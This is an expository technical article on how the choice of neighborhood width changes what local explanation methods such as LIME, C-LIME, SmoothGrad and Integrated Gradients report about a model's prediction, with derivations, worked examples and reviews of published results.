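# How neighborhood scale determines what local explanations of model behavior say

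## What a local linear explanation is and where its width is set

A machine-learning model is a function f that takes the features of a case, x₁, …, x_d, and returns a prediction f(x), which is a single number. A bank's model might take an applicant's income, debts and age and return a probability of default, while an image classifier takes the brightness of many thousands of pixels and returns a score for "gazelle". The formula for f may contain millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from reading it why the bank refused a particular applicant.

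A local linear explanation is a common way round this. It leaves f as it is and approximates it near one input x with a linear function

g(z) = b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + b_d z_d,

whose coefficients people then read as the effects of the features. If b₁ is negative, more income lowers the predicted risk for this applicant. The number assigned to a feature is its attribution, and the simple model g is the surrogate.

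Such explanations can change what people believe about a model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who saw its predictions, 10 trusted it. After they saw local explanations of those predictions, 3 trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

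The explanation depends on what "near" means, though. The neighborhood width, or width, is how far from x the explanation extends, and papers also call it the kernel width, the bandwidth or the noise scale. If f is curved, the best straight line over a short stretch differs from the best one over a long stretch. In *LIME and Neighborhood*, Kopper simulated a target that rises and falls with one feature like a sine wave, trained a random forest on it, and explained a single prediction at two widths. The slope was −4.5 at a width of 0.08 and averaged 0.64 at a width of 2, so the feature's estimated effect at the same point changed from negative to positive.

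### The gradient and SmoothGrad

The oldest of these explanations is the gradient, the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ at x. For a neural network, one computes it by feeding in x and running backpropagation, the routine used in training, back to the input. Each entry is the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes by a vanishingly small amount. The width is therefore zero, and the user does not choose it.

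An explanation with zero width can miss features that matter. A random forest's output is a step function, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A neural network can have a milder version of this problem. If a feature has already pushed the score so high that another small change hardly affects it, the gradient for that feature will be small even though the feature matters a great deal.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, had a different complaint, that gradient maps of images look noisy. Their remedy is short enough to give in full. Make n copies of x. Add to every feature of every copy a random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Compute the gradient at each noisy copy, then average:

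SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · [∇f(x + ε₁) + … + ∇f(x + εₙ)].

Here σ is the width, and changing it changes the explanation's target, which is the mean gradient under that Gaussian. As the number of copies n grows, the average converges to that target.

SmoothGrad's σ applies to each feature separately, so a noisy copy usually lies much further than σ from x. With d features, the typical Euclidean distance is σ√d, or 100σ for 10,000 pixels. Many of the heatmaps show absolute values, which Smilkov and colleagues found made clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. These maps can't show when a pixel's effect has changed sign.

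### LIME and C-LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues built LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) for cases where one can query f but not differentiate it. It runs as follows.

1. Describe x as a string of ones, one for each word of a text or each patch of an image. A one means that the piece is present.
2. Make N altered copies by switching a random selection of the ones to zero. In an image, the corresponding patches turn gray.
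3. Ask f for its prediction on each copy.
4. Give each copy z the weight exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²), where D is a distance. This function is the kernel.
5. Pick K features with the lasso, a regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and fit a weighted least-squares line to those K. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The width σ is used only in the fourth step. A copy at distance σ from x has 37% of the weight of x, and a copy at distance 2σ has less than 2%. σ does not affect the perturbation distribution, from which the copies are drawn.

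For tabular data, the Python package LIME departs from this recipe in ways that affect how to read the coefficients. By default, it cuts each numerical feature into quartiles and sets the surrogate's input to 1 when a copy falls in the same quartile as x and 0 otherwise. A coefficient therefore measures the effect of being in that quartile rather than outside it, not the effect of an extra dollar or year. The final fit uses ridge regression on 5,000 copies, which shrinks the coefficients toward zero. With binning switched off, the package draws the copies from a normal distribution centered on the mean of the training data, unless the user sets an option that centers it on x. By default, then, the copies spread over the whole range of the data, and only the kernel makes the fit local.

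*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) defines C-LIME, a simpler relative of LIME for continuous features that has no kernel. C-LIME draws perturbed copies of x from a Gaussian centered on x with standard deviation σ, queries f on them, and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares, with no weights, binning or limit on the number of features. The argument for dropping the weights is that the Gaussian copies already cluster around x. The width is therefore set by σ, as in SmoothGrad, instead of by a kernel. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the two methods have the same target when they use the same Gaussian, though C-LIME needs only the model's predictions.

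### The usual defaults and the reasons for them

Most users never change the width, so the default determines the explanations they see. The original LIME paper gives no default; Ribeiro and colleagues set the hyper-parameters for their experiments by cross-validation. The familiar default, 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, comes from the Python package, whose documentation gives no reason for it. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) note in *s-LIME* that tabular LIME uses 0.75 "with no further explanation", though they leave out the square root.

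Barrera-Vicent, Paluzo-Hidalgo and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2023), in *The metric-aware kernel-width choice for LIME*, interpret the default width after the fact. Two strings of p zeros and ones are at most √p apart in Euclidean distance, so the default of 0.75√p is 75% of the largest possible distance. This explains the square root, which scales the width with the number of features, but not the choice of 75%. The default is also wide, since the kernel formula gives a copy that differs from x in every feature a weight of exp(−1/0.75²), or 17%, however many features there are.

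The R version is a port of the Python package, but its default weighting is different. According to the package's manual, *lime* (Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty, 2025), it measures distance with Gower's formula, which scales the difference in each feature to between 0 and 1 and averages them. It uses the kernel width only if the user picks another distance. *02 understanding lime*, a working journal that prints the package's code, gives the default weight as 1 minus the Gower distance raised to a power, with the power set to 1. The default therefore has no exponential kernel and no σ. In the journal's trial run on data from bullet comparisons, the first four altered copies received weights between 0.65 and 0.82, so the weighting did not focus sharply on x. Kopper reports the R default as an exponential kernel with a width of √p, but the printed code contradicts this, since even the default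 width for other distances is 0.75√p.

Widths in the R code can't be compared directly with those in the paper, because the code's exponential kernel takes the square root of the published formula. A width of 1 in the code equals a width of about 1.4 in the paper. The code's Gower power also controls the neighborhood's width. In the printed formula, a larger power gives distant copies more weight and so widens the neighborhood. The R Project manual for iml, another package with a LIME-style explainer, also describes the power as a way to set the neighborhood's size, but applies it to the proximity instead of the distance. As described there, a larger power narrows the neighborhood.

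Other software sets the width differently. RapidMiner's *Local Interpretation (LIME)* uses a much smaller multiple of √p, which it describes as a heuristic derived from LIME, while DIANNA's *lime_tabular*, a wrapper around the Python package, fixes the width at 25. For a table with ten features, "LIME at its default" can therefore mean a width of 2.4, 0.6 or 25. Ten binary features can differ by at most 3.2 in Euclidean distance, so at a width of 25 even the most distant copy gets 98% of the full weight, and the fit is effectively global.

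SmoothGrad's σ is conventionally stated as a share of the input range, the gap between the largest and smallest pixel value. Smilkov and colleagues recommend 10–20%. They chose this range by looking at heatmaps from Inception, an image classifier, because they regarded the quantitative evaluation of such maps as an unsolved problem, and they add that "the ideal noise level depends on the input". They also saw little change beyond 50 samples. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still cites their advice for a σ of 5–20% and about 50 samples, alongside its own visual trials.

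Libraries replace the range with a single value. Google PAIR's saliency library and the medical-imaging toolkit MONAI use the same value, and InterpretDL uses a lower one. Xplique and Captum take σ as an absolute standard deviation, so the result depends on how the user has scaled the image. A σ of 0.2 is 20% of the pixel range when pixels run from 0 to 1, but less than 0.1% when they run from 0 to 255.

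| Method | Source | Default or recommended width |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, tables | LIME (Python) | 0.75√p |
| LIME, images | LIME (Python) | 0.25 |
| LIME, tables | Hvitfeldt and colleagues (R) | no kernel width; Gower distance with power 1 |
| LIME, tables | RapidMiner | 0.2√p |
| LIME, tables | DIANNA | 25 |
| SmoothGrad | Smilkov and colleagues | 10–20% of input range |
| SmoothGrad | PAIR's library, via Ecosyste.ms; MONAI | 15% of input range |
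| SmoothGrad | InterpretDL | 10% of input range |
| SmoothGrad | Xplique | standard deviation of 0.2 |

Some of these numbers depend on how many features the input has or on its pixel range. None depends on f, so a model that curves sharply around x gets the same width as one that is nearly linear there.

### Fidelity, and two things called stability

A surrogate can fit badly at any width, so one wants to know how closely it follows the model. That closeness is its fidelity, and the usual measure is R², the coefficient of determination. Take the altered copies in the neighborhood, add up the squared gaps between f and g, and divide by the total squared variation of f around its mean:

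R² = 1 − Σ(f(z) − g(z))² / Σ(f(z) − f̄)².

A value of 1 means the line reproduces the model exactly on those copies, 0 means it does no better than the best constant, and negative values are possible. The Python package returns R² with every explanation, in line with Ribeiro and colleagues' suggestion that users see an estimate of faithfulness. R² can be low. When Gaudel and colleagues examined how a random forest classified two wines, the surrogate accounted for at most 60% of the model's variation over the widths they tried.

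R² depends on the neighborhood as well as the line, because both sums run over a particular set of copies. The same line can score well on a narrow neighborhood and badly on a wide one. A user cannot just pick the width with the highest score because, as Kopper points out, many lines fit extremely well when a neighborhood is small enough to hold only one observation.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested fidelity on classifiers simple enough that the features they used were known, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those features. This is good evidence that LIME can find the right features at a tuned width, but it doesn't show whether their order or signs would stay the same at a different width.

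The word "stability" causes more confusion than "fidelity" because papers use it for two properties. Gaudel and colleagues write of "instability" when an explanation changes with the width, which is width sensitivity. Barrera-Vicent and colleagues mean run-to-run stability, the agreement between repeated runs at one width, which they score by how far the confidence intervals of the coefficients overlap. If LIME is run repeatedly on Kopper's random forest at a width of 0.08, with fresh random copies each time, any scatter in the slope is a lack of run-to-run stability. The change in slope from −4.5 at that width to an average of 0.64 at a width of 2 is width sensitivity. Using more copies would reduce the scatter but would not remove the change caused by the width.

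An explanation can therefore be almost perfectly repeatable even when its content depends on an arbitrary setting. On a breast-cancer data set with 30 features, Barrera-Vicent and colleagues measured a run-to-run score of 99.4 out of 100 for LIME's default width with Euclidean distance. That score doesn't measure how the explanation would differ at another width. When they kept the width at 4.1 but switched to Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences feature by feature, the score fell to 9.5. The largest possible distance had grown from about 5.5 to 30, so the neighborhood had in effect shrunk. Rescaling the width to 75% of the new maximum brought the score back to 99.4.

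## How the fitted slope depends on the width

When Kopper widened the neighborhood from 0.08 to 2, the fitted slope changed sign. With Gaussian copies, we can calculate such a change exactly without sampling, because the slope at each width has a simple formula.

### The slope is the gradient of a blurred model

Take C-LIME, whose copies of x are x + ε, with Gaussian noise ε of standard deviation σ, and start with a single feature. With unlimited copies, the least-squares slope is the covariance of the noise and the prediction, divided by the variance of the noise. Since the noise has mean zero, that is

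slope = E[ε f(x + ε)] / σ².

A Gaussian density p has the special property that p′(ε) = −ε p(ε)/σ². One can therefore replace ε p(ε) with −σ² p′(ε) and integrate by parts, which moves the derivative from p to f:

∫ ε f(x + ε) p(ε) dε = −σ² ∫ f(x + ε) p′(ε) dε = σ² ∫ f′(x + ε) p(ε) dε.

The σ² cancels, leaving

slope = E[f′(x + ε)].

By Stein's lemma, the fitted slope equals the average gradient, which is what SmoothGrad estimates. Agarwal and colleagues use the lemma to prove this for any number of features, including when the noise is correlated across features. The slopes are then Σ⁻¹cov(a, f(a)), where a is a noisy copy of the input and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. If the noise is independent across features, each slope depends only on how f varies with that feature.

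At width σ, the fitted slope E[∇f(x + ε)] is also the ordinary gradient of a different function, the blurred model f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)]. This model replaces each prediction of f with a weighted average of the predictions around it. The slope and the gradient are equal because averaging and differentiating can be done in either order. The fitted line passes through f_σ(x) at the input, not f(x), so it can miss the prediction it is meant to explain.

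The width, not the number of noisy copies, determines the exact value that the estimate approaches as more copies are averaged. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* that SmoothGrad's average for an example image settled at around 50 to 70 copies.

Agarwal and colleagues bound how many copies this takes. For both methods the bound grows with the inverse square of the tolerated error, and for C-LIME it also grows when σ becomes very small or very large. They tested σ² = 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on a neural network that predicted bankruptcy from 15 financial measures of Polish companies. Contrary to what the bound suggests for small widths, the two methods agreed soonest at the smallest one. They suspect that their worst-case analysis accounts for the difference. These tests compare the two methods at the same width, so they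 do not measure how much an explanation changes between widths.

The identity needs a stronger condition than the one Agarwal and colleagues give. Their statement of Stein's lemma requires only that f have a gradient almost everywhere. Suppose f is 0 below a threshold and 1 above it, and we explain it at the threshold. The gradient is zero everywhere else, so SmoothGrad returns 0 at every width. C-LIME returns 1/(σ√(2π)), which is about 4 at σ = 0.1 and 0.4 at σ = 1. Random forests are made of such jumps, so the two methods give different slopes for them. C-LIME's slope still equals the gradient of the blurred model f_σ. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) proves that f_σ is differentiable, with the gradient that Stein's formula gives, whenever f² has a finite average under the noise. Networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive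 ones through, have kinks but no jumps, so they obey the full identity.

The ridge penalty that some implementations add to the fit also affects the target. Agarwal and colleagues show that a penalty λ on the average squared error replaces Σ with Σ + λI, which for independent noise multiplies every slope by σ²/(σ² + λ). With λ = 0.01, the penalty halves the slopes at σ = 0.1 but reduces them by only about 1% at σ = 1. At any one width, all slopes shrink by the same factor, so they keep their order and signs, but the sizes of slopes at different widths are no longer comparable.

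The average also covers every copy the noise produces, however unrealistic. Zhou and colleagues ran SmoothGrad on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with σ set to 20% of the pixel range. Every photograph produced copies with impossible pixel values, and about 12.6% of all noisy pixel values fell outside the range. At that width, the blurred model partly reflects how the network behaves on inputs that cannot occur.

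### One model at six widths

Consider the model

f(x₁, x₂) = −0.5x₁ + 0.3 sin(5x₁) + 0.4x₂,

explained at the origin. Over long distances x₁ pushes the prediction down. On top of that trend sits a ripple that happens to be rising steeply at the origin. The effect of x₂ is the same everywhere.

The gradient for x₁ is −0.5 + 1.5 cos(5x₁). Under Gaussian noise the average of cos(kε) is exp(−k²σ²/2), so with k = 5

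slope of x₁ = −0.5 + 1.5 exp(−12.5σ²),

and the slope of x₂ is 0.4 at every width. R² has an exact value too. The line accounts for a variance of (b₁² + 0.16)σ², where b₁ is the slope of x₁, and the total variance of f is 0.41σ² − 1.5σ² exp(−12.5σ²) + 0.045(1 − exp(−50σ²)). R² is the first divided by the second.

| Width σ | Slope of x₁ | Slope of x₂ | Larger attribution | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
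| close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | x₁ | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.40 | x₁ | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.40 | x₁, barely | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | −0.01 | 0.40 | x₂ | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | −0.43 | 0.40 | x₁ | 0.66 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.40 | x₁ | 0.90 |

The slope of x₁ changes sign at σ = 0.296. Its magnitude falls below that of x₂'s slope at σ = 0.202 and exceeds it again at σ = 0.465. A user who looked only at unsigned attributions would see x₁ ranked first at both σ = 0.1 and σ = 1 and might conclude that the explanation was stable.

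A high R² does not guarantee that the slope on x₁ keeps its sign at other widths. R² is 0.98 at σ = 0.1 and 0.90 at σ = 1, so both lines fit well in their own neighborhoods, but their slopes on x₁ have opposite signs. Each sign matches the model's behavior at its own scale, since raising x₁ from 0 to 0.1 raises the prediction by 0.09, while raising it from 0 to 1 lowers the prediction by 0.79. R² is lowest, about 0.38, close to the width at which the slope changes sign, and nearly all of that 0.38 comes from x₂. A low R² here does indicate that the line misses something about x₁, but a user can raise R² by either narrowing or widening the neighborhood, and the two choices give slopes of opposite sign.

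Sampling error is small compared with the gap of 1.26 between the two targets. With 1,000 copies, SmoothGrad's estimate for x₁ has a standard error of about 0.007 at σ = 0.1 and 0.03 at σ = 0.5.

It is tempting to put all this down to curvature, but curvature alone doesn't move the slope. If f is a parabola, the least-squares line rises or falls as σ grows and its slope stays fixed, because the noise is symmetric and the steeper gradients on one side of x cancel the shallower ones on the other. What moves the slope is a change in the curvature. For a smooth function of one feature and a small width,

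slope ≈ f′(x) + (σ²/2) f‴(x).

In the example, the third derivative at the origin is −37.5, so for small σ the fitted slope is approximately 1 − 18.75σ². At σ = 0.1 this approximation gives 0.81, compared with the exact value of 0.82.

In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) show that, for a class of neural networks, the distance between the smoothed and the single-point gradient is at most proportional to σ and to the square root of the number of pixels. The actual distance can grow differently. In the example it is 1.5(1 − exp(−12.5σ²)), which grows with σ² at first and then levels off at 1.5. But their bound on how much a saliency map changes when one training example changes falls as σ rises. Similarly, Agarwal and colleagues show that the explanation changes between nearby inputs at a rate at most proportional to 1/σ. These stability results don't establish whether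 the wide or the narrow slope answers the user's question.

### Fast and slow variation

To explain why the ripple disappeared and the trend remained, *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) treats f as a sum of waves. Frequency here describes how the score varies with a pixel's value, not how brightness varies across the picture. In a high-frequency component, the score swings up and down as a single pixel gradually gets brighter.

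Two things then happen to a wave sin(kx). Differentiation multiplies its height by k, so fast waves gain the most. Gaussian blurring multiplies it by exp(−k²σ²/2), so fast waves also lose the most. The combined factor,

k exp(−k²σ²/2),

is small for slow waves, small again for very fast ones, and largest at k = 1/σ. Engineers call this a band-pass filter. At zero width there is no blurring and the fastest waves dominate, which is a plausible reason for the speckled look of raw gradient maps. As σ grows, the band moves toward slower waves. The ripple in the example has k = 5, and its contribution to the slope falls to 88% of its original size at σ = 0.1, 32% at 0.3 and 4% at 0.5.

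Gaussian noise can weaken a wave's contribution but can't reverse it, because exp(−k²σ²/2) is always positive. The slope can change sign only if at least two components, such as the ripple and the trend, have opposite signs and shrink at different rates. Integrated Gradients instead averages the gradient evenly along a straight line from a baseline, often a black image, to the input. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the sign of such an average can change with the length of the line even when the pixel contributes through only one wave, and conclude that a negative attribution need not mean a negative contribution.

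They also point out that when the noise is symmetric around x, the fitted slope depends only on the odd part of the model, the part that changes sign when the features are reflected around x. Adding 2x₁² or cos(5x₁) to the worked example would not change any slope in the table, although it would lower R².

One of their theorems states that any perturbation weakens high-frequency components, but the proof requires the noise to have a density, as Gaussian and uniform noise do. LIME switches features on and off, and this kind of noise has no density. Under it, a high-frequency wave that completes many cycles between "off" and "on" can influence the fit as much as a low-frequency one.

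### Squared gradients do not fade

Some saliency methods square each entry of the gradient before averaging. The variant of SmoothGrad that does so, SmoothGrad-Squared, gives attributions that are never negative, and much of the frequency analysis concerns it. Mehrpanah and colleagues derive the formula

E[(∇f)²] = 4π² ∫ ω² S_f(ω) S_√p(ω) dω.

Here ω is frequency in cycles per unit, and S_f is the power spectrum of f, which gives the strength of each wave. S_√p is the power spectrum of the square root of the noise density. For Gaussian noise the last factor is proportional to exp(−8π²σ²ω²), so a wave's contribution should vanish as the width σ grows.

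It doesn't. Take f = sin(kx) at the origin. The gradient is k cos(kx), and its average square is

k²(1 + exp(−2k²σ²))/2,

which falls from k² to k²/2 and stays there. The reason is simple enough. In a wide neighborhood the positive and negative gradients of a wave cancel, but their squares are all positive and have nothing to cancel against.

One step of the derivation is wrong. By Parseval's theorem, the integral of a squared function equals the integral of its squared Fourier transform. Here the function is the gradient multiplied by √p, and the transform of a product is the convolution of the two transforms, so the correct expression convolves the transforms first and then squares the result. Mehrpanah and colleagues instead convolve the gradient with √p, which gives a function whose spectrum is a product. They then equate the integral of that function's square over all positions with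 the average squared gradient around x, which is a different quantity.

A second check does not assume endless waves. The power spectrum S_f gives the strength of each wave in f but not the position of its peaks, so shifting f sideways leaves S_f unchanged. If the formula were right, every input would get the same attribution, even if f were steepest at one input and flat at another.

The correct behavior is easier to see without any Fourier analysis. An average of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance:

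E[(∇f)²] = (E[∇f])² + Var(∇f).

As the width grows, a wave's contribution moves from the first term to the second. In the worked example, the averaged squared gradient of x₁ is 1.0 near zero width, 0.73 at σ = 0.1, 0.90 at σ = 0.3 and about 1.37 at σ = 1. For x₂ it is 0.16 at every width. Squaring therefore keeps x₁ ranked first throughout, but hides that its effect has changed direction.

This leaves intact the paper's analysis of plain gradients, including the band-pass filter above, and its result about signs in Integrated Gradients. It invalidates the claim that SmoothGrad-Squared is itself a band-pass filter, and the published proof that its rankings can reverse as σ changes. That proof compares two pixels that contribute through pure waves of different frequency, but for two sine waves of equal height centered on the input, the faster one has the larger averaged squared gradient at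 every width. Rankings can still reverse in other models. With f = sin(x₁) + 0.8x₂ at the origin, the averaged squared gradient for x₁ falls from 1 toward 0.5 as σ grows, while the value for x₂ stays at 0.64, so the order changes at a σ of about 0.8. The derivations of two proposals also fail: choosing σ by the similarity of two spectra, and SpectralLens, which averages squared gradients over many widths. Their measured performance does not depend on those derivations.

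The product form does hold when one integrates over all inputs with equal weight. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) use it this way in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* to measure the total gap between a model's gradients and those of its smoothed stand-in. The gap depends mainly on the fast variation that smoothing removes, so smoothing should change the gradients less in a model with less of that variation. They tested this with a proxy, the average spatial frequency of the heatmap, on small convolutional networks trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. SmoothGrad lowered the average from 0.390 to 0.286 in a network with ReLUs, but only from 0.202 to 0.196 in one trained with a smoother version of the ReLU. How much SmoothGrad changes an explanation can therefore depend on the network, even when the kind of noise is the same.

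### Eight methods as eight neighborhoods

So far, only the width has varied, within one kind of neighborhood. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) treats the choice of explanation method as partly a choice of neighborhood. It defines an explanation as the simple model g that minimizes the average loss between f and g over a neighborhood of x. Methods differ in their class of simple models, their loss, their noise, and how they combine that noise with x to generate the neighborhood. The paper shows that eight well-known methods fit linear models in this way.

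Four of the eight methods are new here. This version of Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient by the input. Gradient × Input multiplies only the gradient at x by the input. Occlusion sets one feature at a time to zero and records the drop in the prediction. KernelSHAP resembles LIME, but its kernel comes from Shapley values, a game theory rule for dividing a payoff among players.

| Method | How it makes copies of x | Loss |
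|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | adds Gaussian noise of width σ | squared error |
| SmoothGrad | adds Gaussian noise of width σ | gradient matching |
| Gradient | adds Gaussian noise, σ tending to 0 | gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | multiplies x by a random number from 0 to 1 | gradient matching |
| Gradient × Input | multiplies x by a number tending to 1 | gradient matching |
| LIME | sets random features to zero, exponential kernel | squared error |
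| KernelSHAP | sets random features to zero, Shapley kernel | squared error |
| Occlusion | sets one feature to zero | squared error |

Squared error compares the predictions of f and g, while gradient matching compares their gradients. A linear g has the same gradient everywhere, so gradient matching looks for the one vector with the smallest average squared distance to the gradients of f at the copies. That vector is their mean, which is exactly SmoothGrad's average for any set of copies. Squared error returns this average only in the limit of many copies, by Stein's lemma.

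Only C-LIME, SmoothGrad and LIME let the user set a width. The other five methods fix it by definition. Integrated Gradients, for instance, averages gradients all the way to the baseline, however far away that is. Two of these methods may therefore give different explanations of a prediction for the same reason that one method gives different explanations at two widths. Han and colleagues add that LIME fits the framework only loosely when f takes continuous features, because its surrogate takes zeros and ones and so has a different domain from f.

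### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues use the framework to derive what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d(f, G) be the largest error, over all possible inputs, of the best simple model in the class G. If an explanation g fits well in one neighborhood of x, its largest error in some other neighborhood of x is at least d(f, G).

The proof uses the input at which g fits worst. The second neighborhood consists of the points on the straight line from x to that input. The largest error of g on this neighborhood is at least its error at that input, which is at least the worst error of the best simple model. If f is linear, d is zero and the theorem's lower bound is trivial, as expected, since every width then gives the same slopes.

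This result is weaker than its name suggests. The proof constructs the second neighborhood to include the point where the line fits worst, which may be far from x and from any real data. Nothing guarantees that another line would do better there. The theorem also concerns the largest error, not the average, so a line could fit almost perfectly along the segment, fail only at the very end, and still satisfy it.

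The theorem gives no basis for choosing between Gaussian widths. Gaussian noise of any width can in principle land anywhere, so for a given line the largest possible error is the same at σ = 0.1 as at σ = 1.

In the worked example, the lines fitted at σ = 0.1 and σ = 1 each fit well at their own width but poorly at the other. The R² of the line fitted at σ = 0.1 falls from 0.98 to about −3 when it is scored at σ = 1. The R² of the line fitted at σ = 1 falls from 0.90 to about −1.1 when it is scored at σ = 0.1. The negative values mean that each line predicts worse than a constant at the other width.

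Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study how much an explanation narrows down what f could be. They call an explanation informative if the functions consistent with it form a less complex set than the functions consistent with the prediction alone. If we know only that f is differentiable, the gradient at one point is not informative, because a function can have any gradient at x and do almost anything a short distance away. The gradient becomes informative if we also know that the gradients and curvature of f are small, or if someone guarantees that the explanation holds throughout a stated region. A width alone does not provide this guarantee. In the worked example, the line at σ = 0.3 leaves 62% of the model's variation unexplained.

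### What the experiments tested

Han and colleagues tested the framework on two data sets. One, from the World Health Organization, has 2,938 observations of 20 features for predicting life expectancy. The other has 9,871 applications for home-equity credit, with 24 features for predicting late payment. They trained a linear or logistic regression and three neural networks, with three, five and eight hidden layers, on each data set. They then explained 100 test cases from each, using 1,000 copies for the methods that need them.

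Standard implementations and their counterparts in the framework gave very similar explanations, and SmoothGrad's explanations approached the plain gradient's as σ shrank. When the model was linear, the gradient and SmoothGrad recovered its weights, whereas LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input recovered the weights multiplied by the input. No method did best on every test of identifying important features. Those five methods did best when the test replaced features with zero, while SmoothGrad and the gradient did best when it added Gaussian noise to them.

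Han and colleagues offer the third finding as an illustration of the no-free-lunch theorem, but it has a simpler cause.

The same split appeared with the linear models, to which the theorem does not apply. Setting a feature to zero changes a linear prediction by the weight times the feature's value, and adding noise to the feature changes it by the weight times the noise. Methods therefore score better on the test that measures changes in the same units as their attributions.

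The neural networks were also close to linear. On life expectancy, their mean squared test error was about 8.2 × 10⁻⁵, against 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ for linear regression. On credit, they classified 75% of test cases correctly, against 74% for logistic regression. The width has little effect on the fitted slope when a model is this close to linear. The tests of feature importance compared zeroing with Gaussian noise, not one Gaussian width with another, so they don't estimate how often changing σ alone would reorder the features or reverse a sign.

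## From single-point gradients to smoothed gradients in neural networks

Image classifiers are far more nonlinear than the networks that Han and colleagues tested, which were nearly linear. The gradient of an image classifier can be exactly right at one input and still be no guide to the classifier's behavior a short distance away, because of how ReLU networks are built.

### Exact slopes in tiny regions

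A single ReLU is a straight line on each side of zero. A network adds and nests many ReLUs, so its output is linear in its input as long as no unit switches on or off. Inputs that share the same pattern of on and off units form a linear region. Within that region, a linear function with the same gradient can match the network exactly, with an R² of 1. At the region's edge, a unit switches and the gradient changes abruptly.

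Two ReLUs are enough to show what this does to an explanation. Take

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.01),

whose slope is 0 below zero, 1 between 0 and 0.01, and −1 above that. At x = 0.005 the gradient is 1. SmoothGrad averages the slopes of the three pieces, weighting each by the share of noisy copies that land in it. The average is 0.52 at a width of 0.005, 0.07 at 0.01 and −0.44 at 0.1, where only 4% of the copies still land in the middle piece.

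The linear regions of a real network are also small. Near x, the input z to each unit is linear, so the unit switches at a distance of |z(x)| / ‖∇z(x)‖ from x. The smallest of these distances over all units is the distance to the nearest region boundary. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) reports this distance for a four-layer network that classified handwritten MNIST digits with 98% accuracy. Over 10,000 test images, the median was 0.0006 and the largest was 0.0091. If pixels run from 0 to 1, SmoothGrad with noise at 15% of that range places its copies of a 28 × 28 digit about 4.2 from the original, roughly 7,000 times the median distance to a boundary.

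No two of the 10,000 test images shared a region, so the gradient at each image was exact for only that image in the test set. The local mass, the share of real data inside the region, was about as low as it could be.

Networks with more units have smaller linear regions. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that the average distance to a boundary in a randomly initialized network is at least a constant divided by the number of units. When they trained small networks on MNIST, the average stayed between about 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of units throughout training. For a network with 200 units, that range is 0.002 to 0.0075.

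The number of linear regions that a fixed σ spans also depends on how long the network was trained. Hanin and Rolnick saw the regions grow early in training and then shrink, and *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) describes the same sequence over 20 epochs around training data, test data and random points. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, replicate an earlier finding that the number of regions near the data drops sharply when training continues long after the network fits its data.

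Even if the region is tiny, the gradient can still be useful beyond it, because crossing one boundary switches one unit out of hundreds or thousands and may barely change the slope. Its usefulness there depends on how much the gradient changes over the distances a user cares about.

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of 1,735 ImageNet photographs and recomputed the gradient. They compared the heatmaps from before and after by Spearman correlation, which depends only on how the pixels rank. They tested two ordinary classifiers and two robust ones, trained to resist small malicious changes to the image. The average correlation was about 36 times higher for the robust pair. Since no correlation exceeds 1, the ordinary classifiers must have averaged less than 0.03, which means that after the noise was added, their gradients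 ranked the pixels in an almost unrelated order.

Training can also enlarge the regions directly. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) proposes a penalty that pushes boundaries away from the training points, because the regions of normally trained networks are too small to give meaningful guarantees of robustness. Using a different penalty, Lee and colleagues raised the median distance to a boundary on MNIST from 0.0006 to 0.0092 without reducing accuracy. They also tested their penalty on a much larger network, an 18-layer ResNet that classifies photographs, by measuring how much the gradient changed at random points in a small box around each image. The penalty reduced the median change by only 6%.

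### Expected frequency and the explanation gap

Heatmaps of raw gradients look grainy. Mehrpanah and colleagues, in their work on complexity and faithfulness, ask whether the grain is really noise or a product of the network's structure. To measure it they define the expected frequency of a heatmap e:

EF(e) = ∫ ω S(ω) dω.

Here S(ω) is the share of the heatmap's power at spatial frequency ω, averaged over all directions in the picture. The expected frequency is low for a map of broad patches and high for a speckled one. Before it is computed, the pixel values are replaced with ranks so that a few extreme pixels do not dominate.

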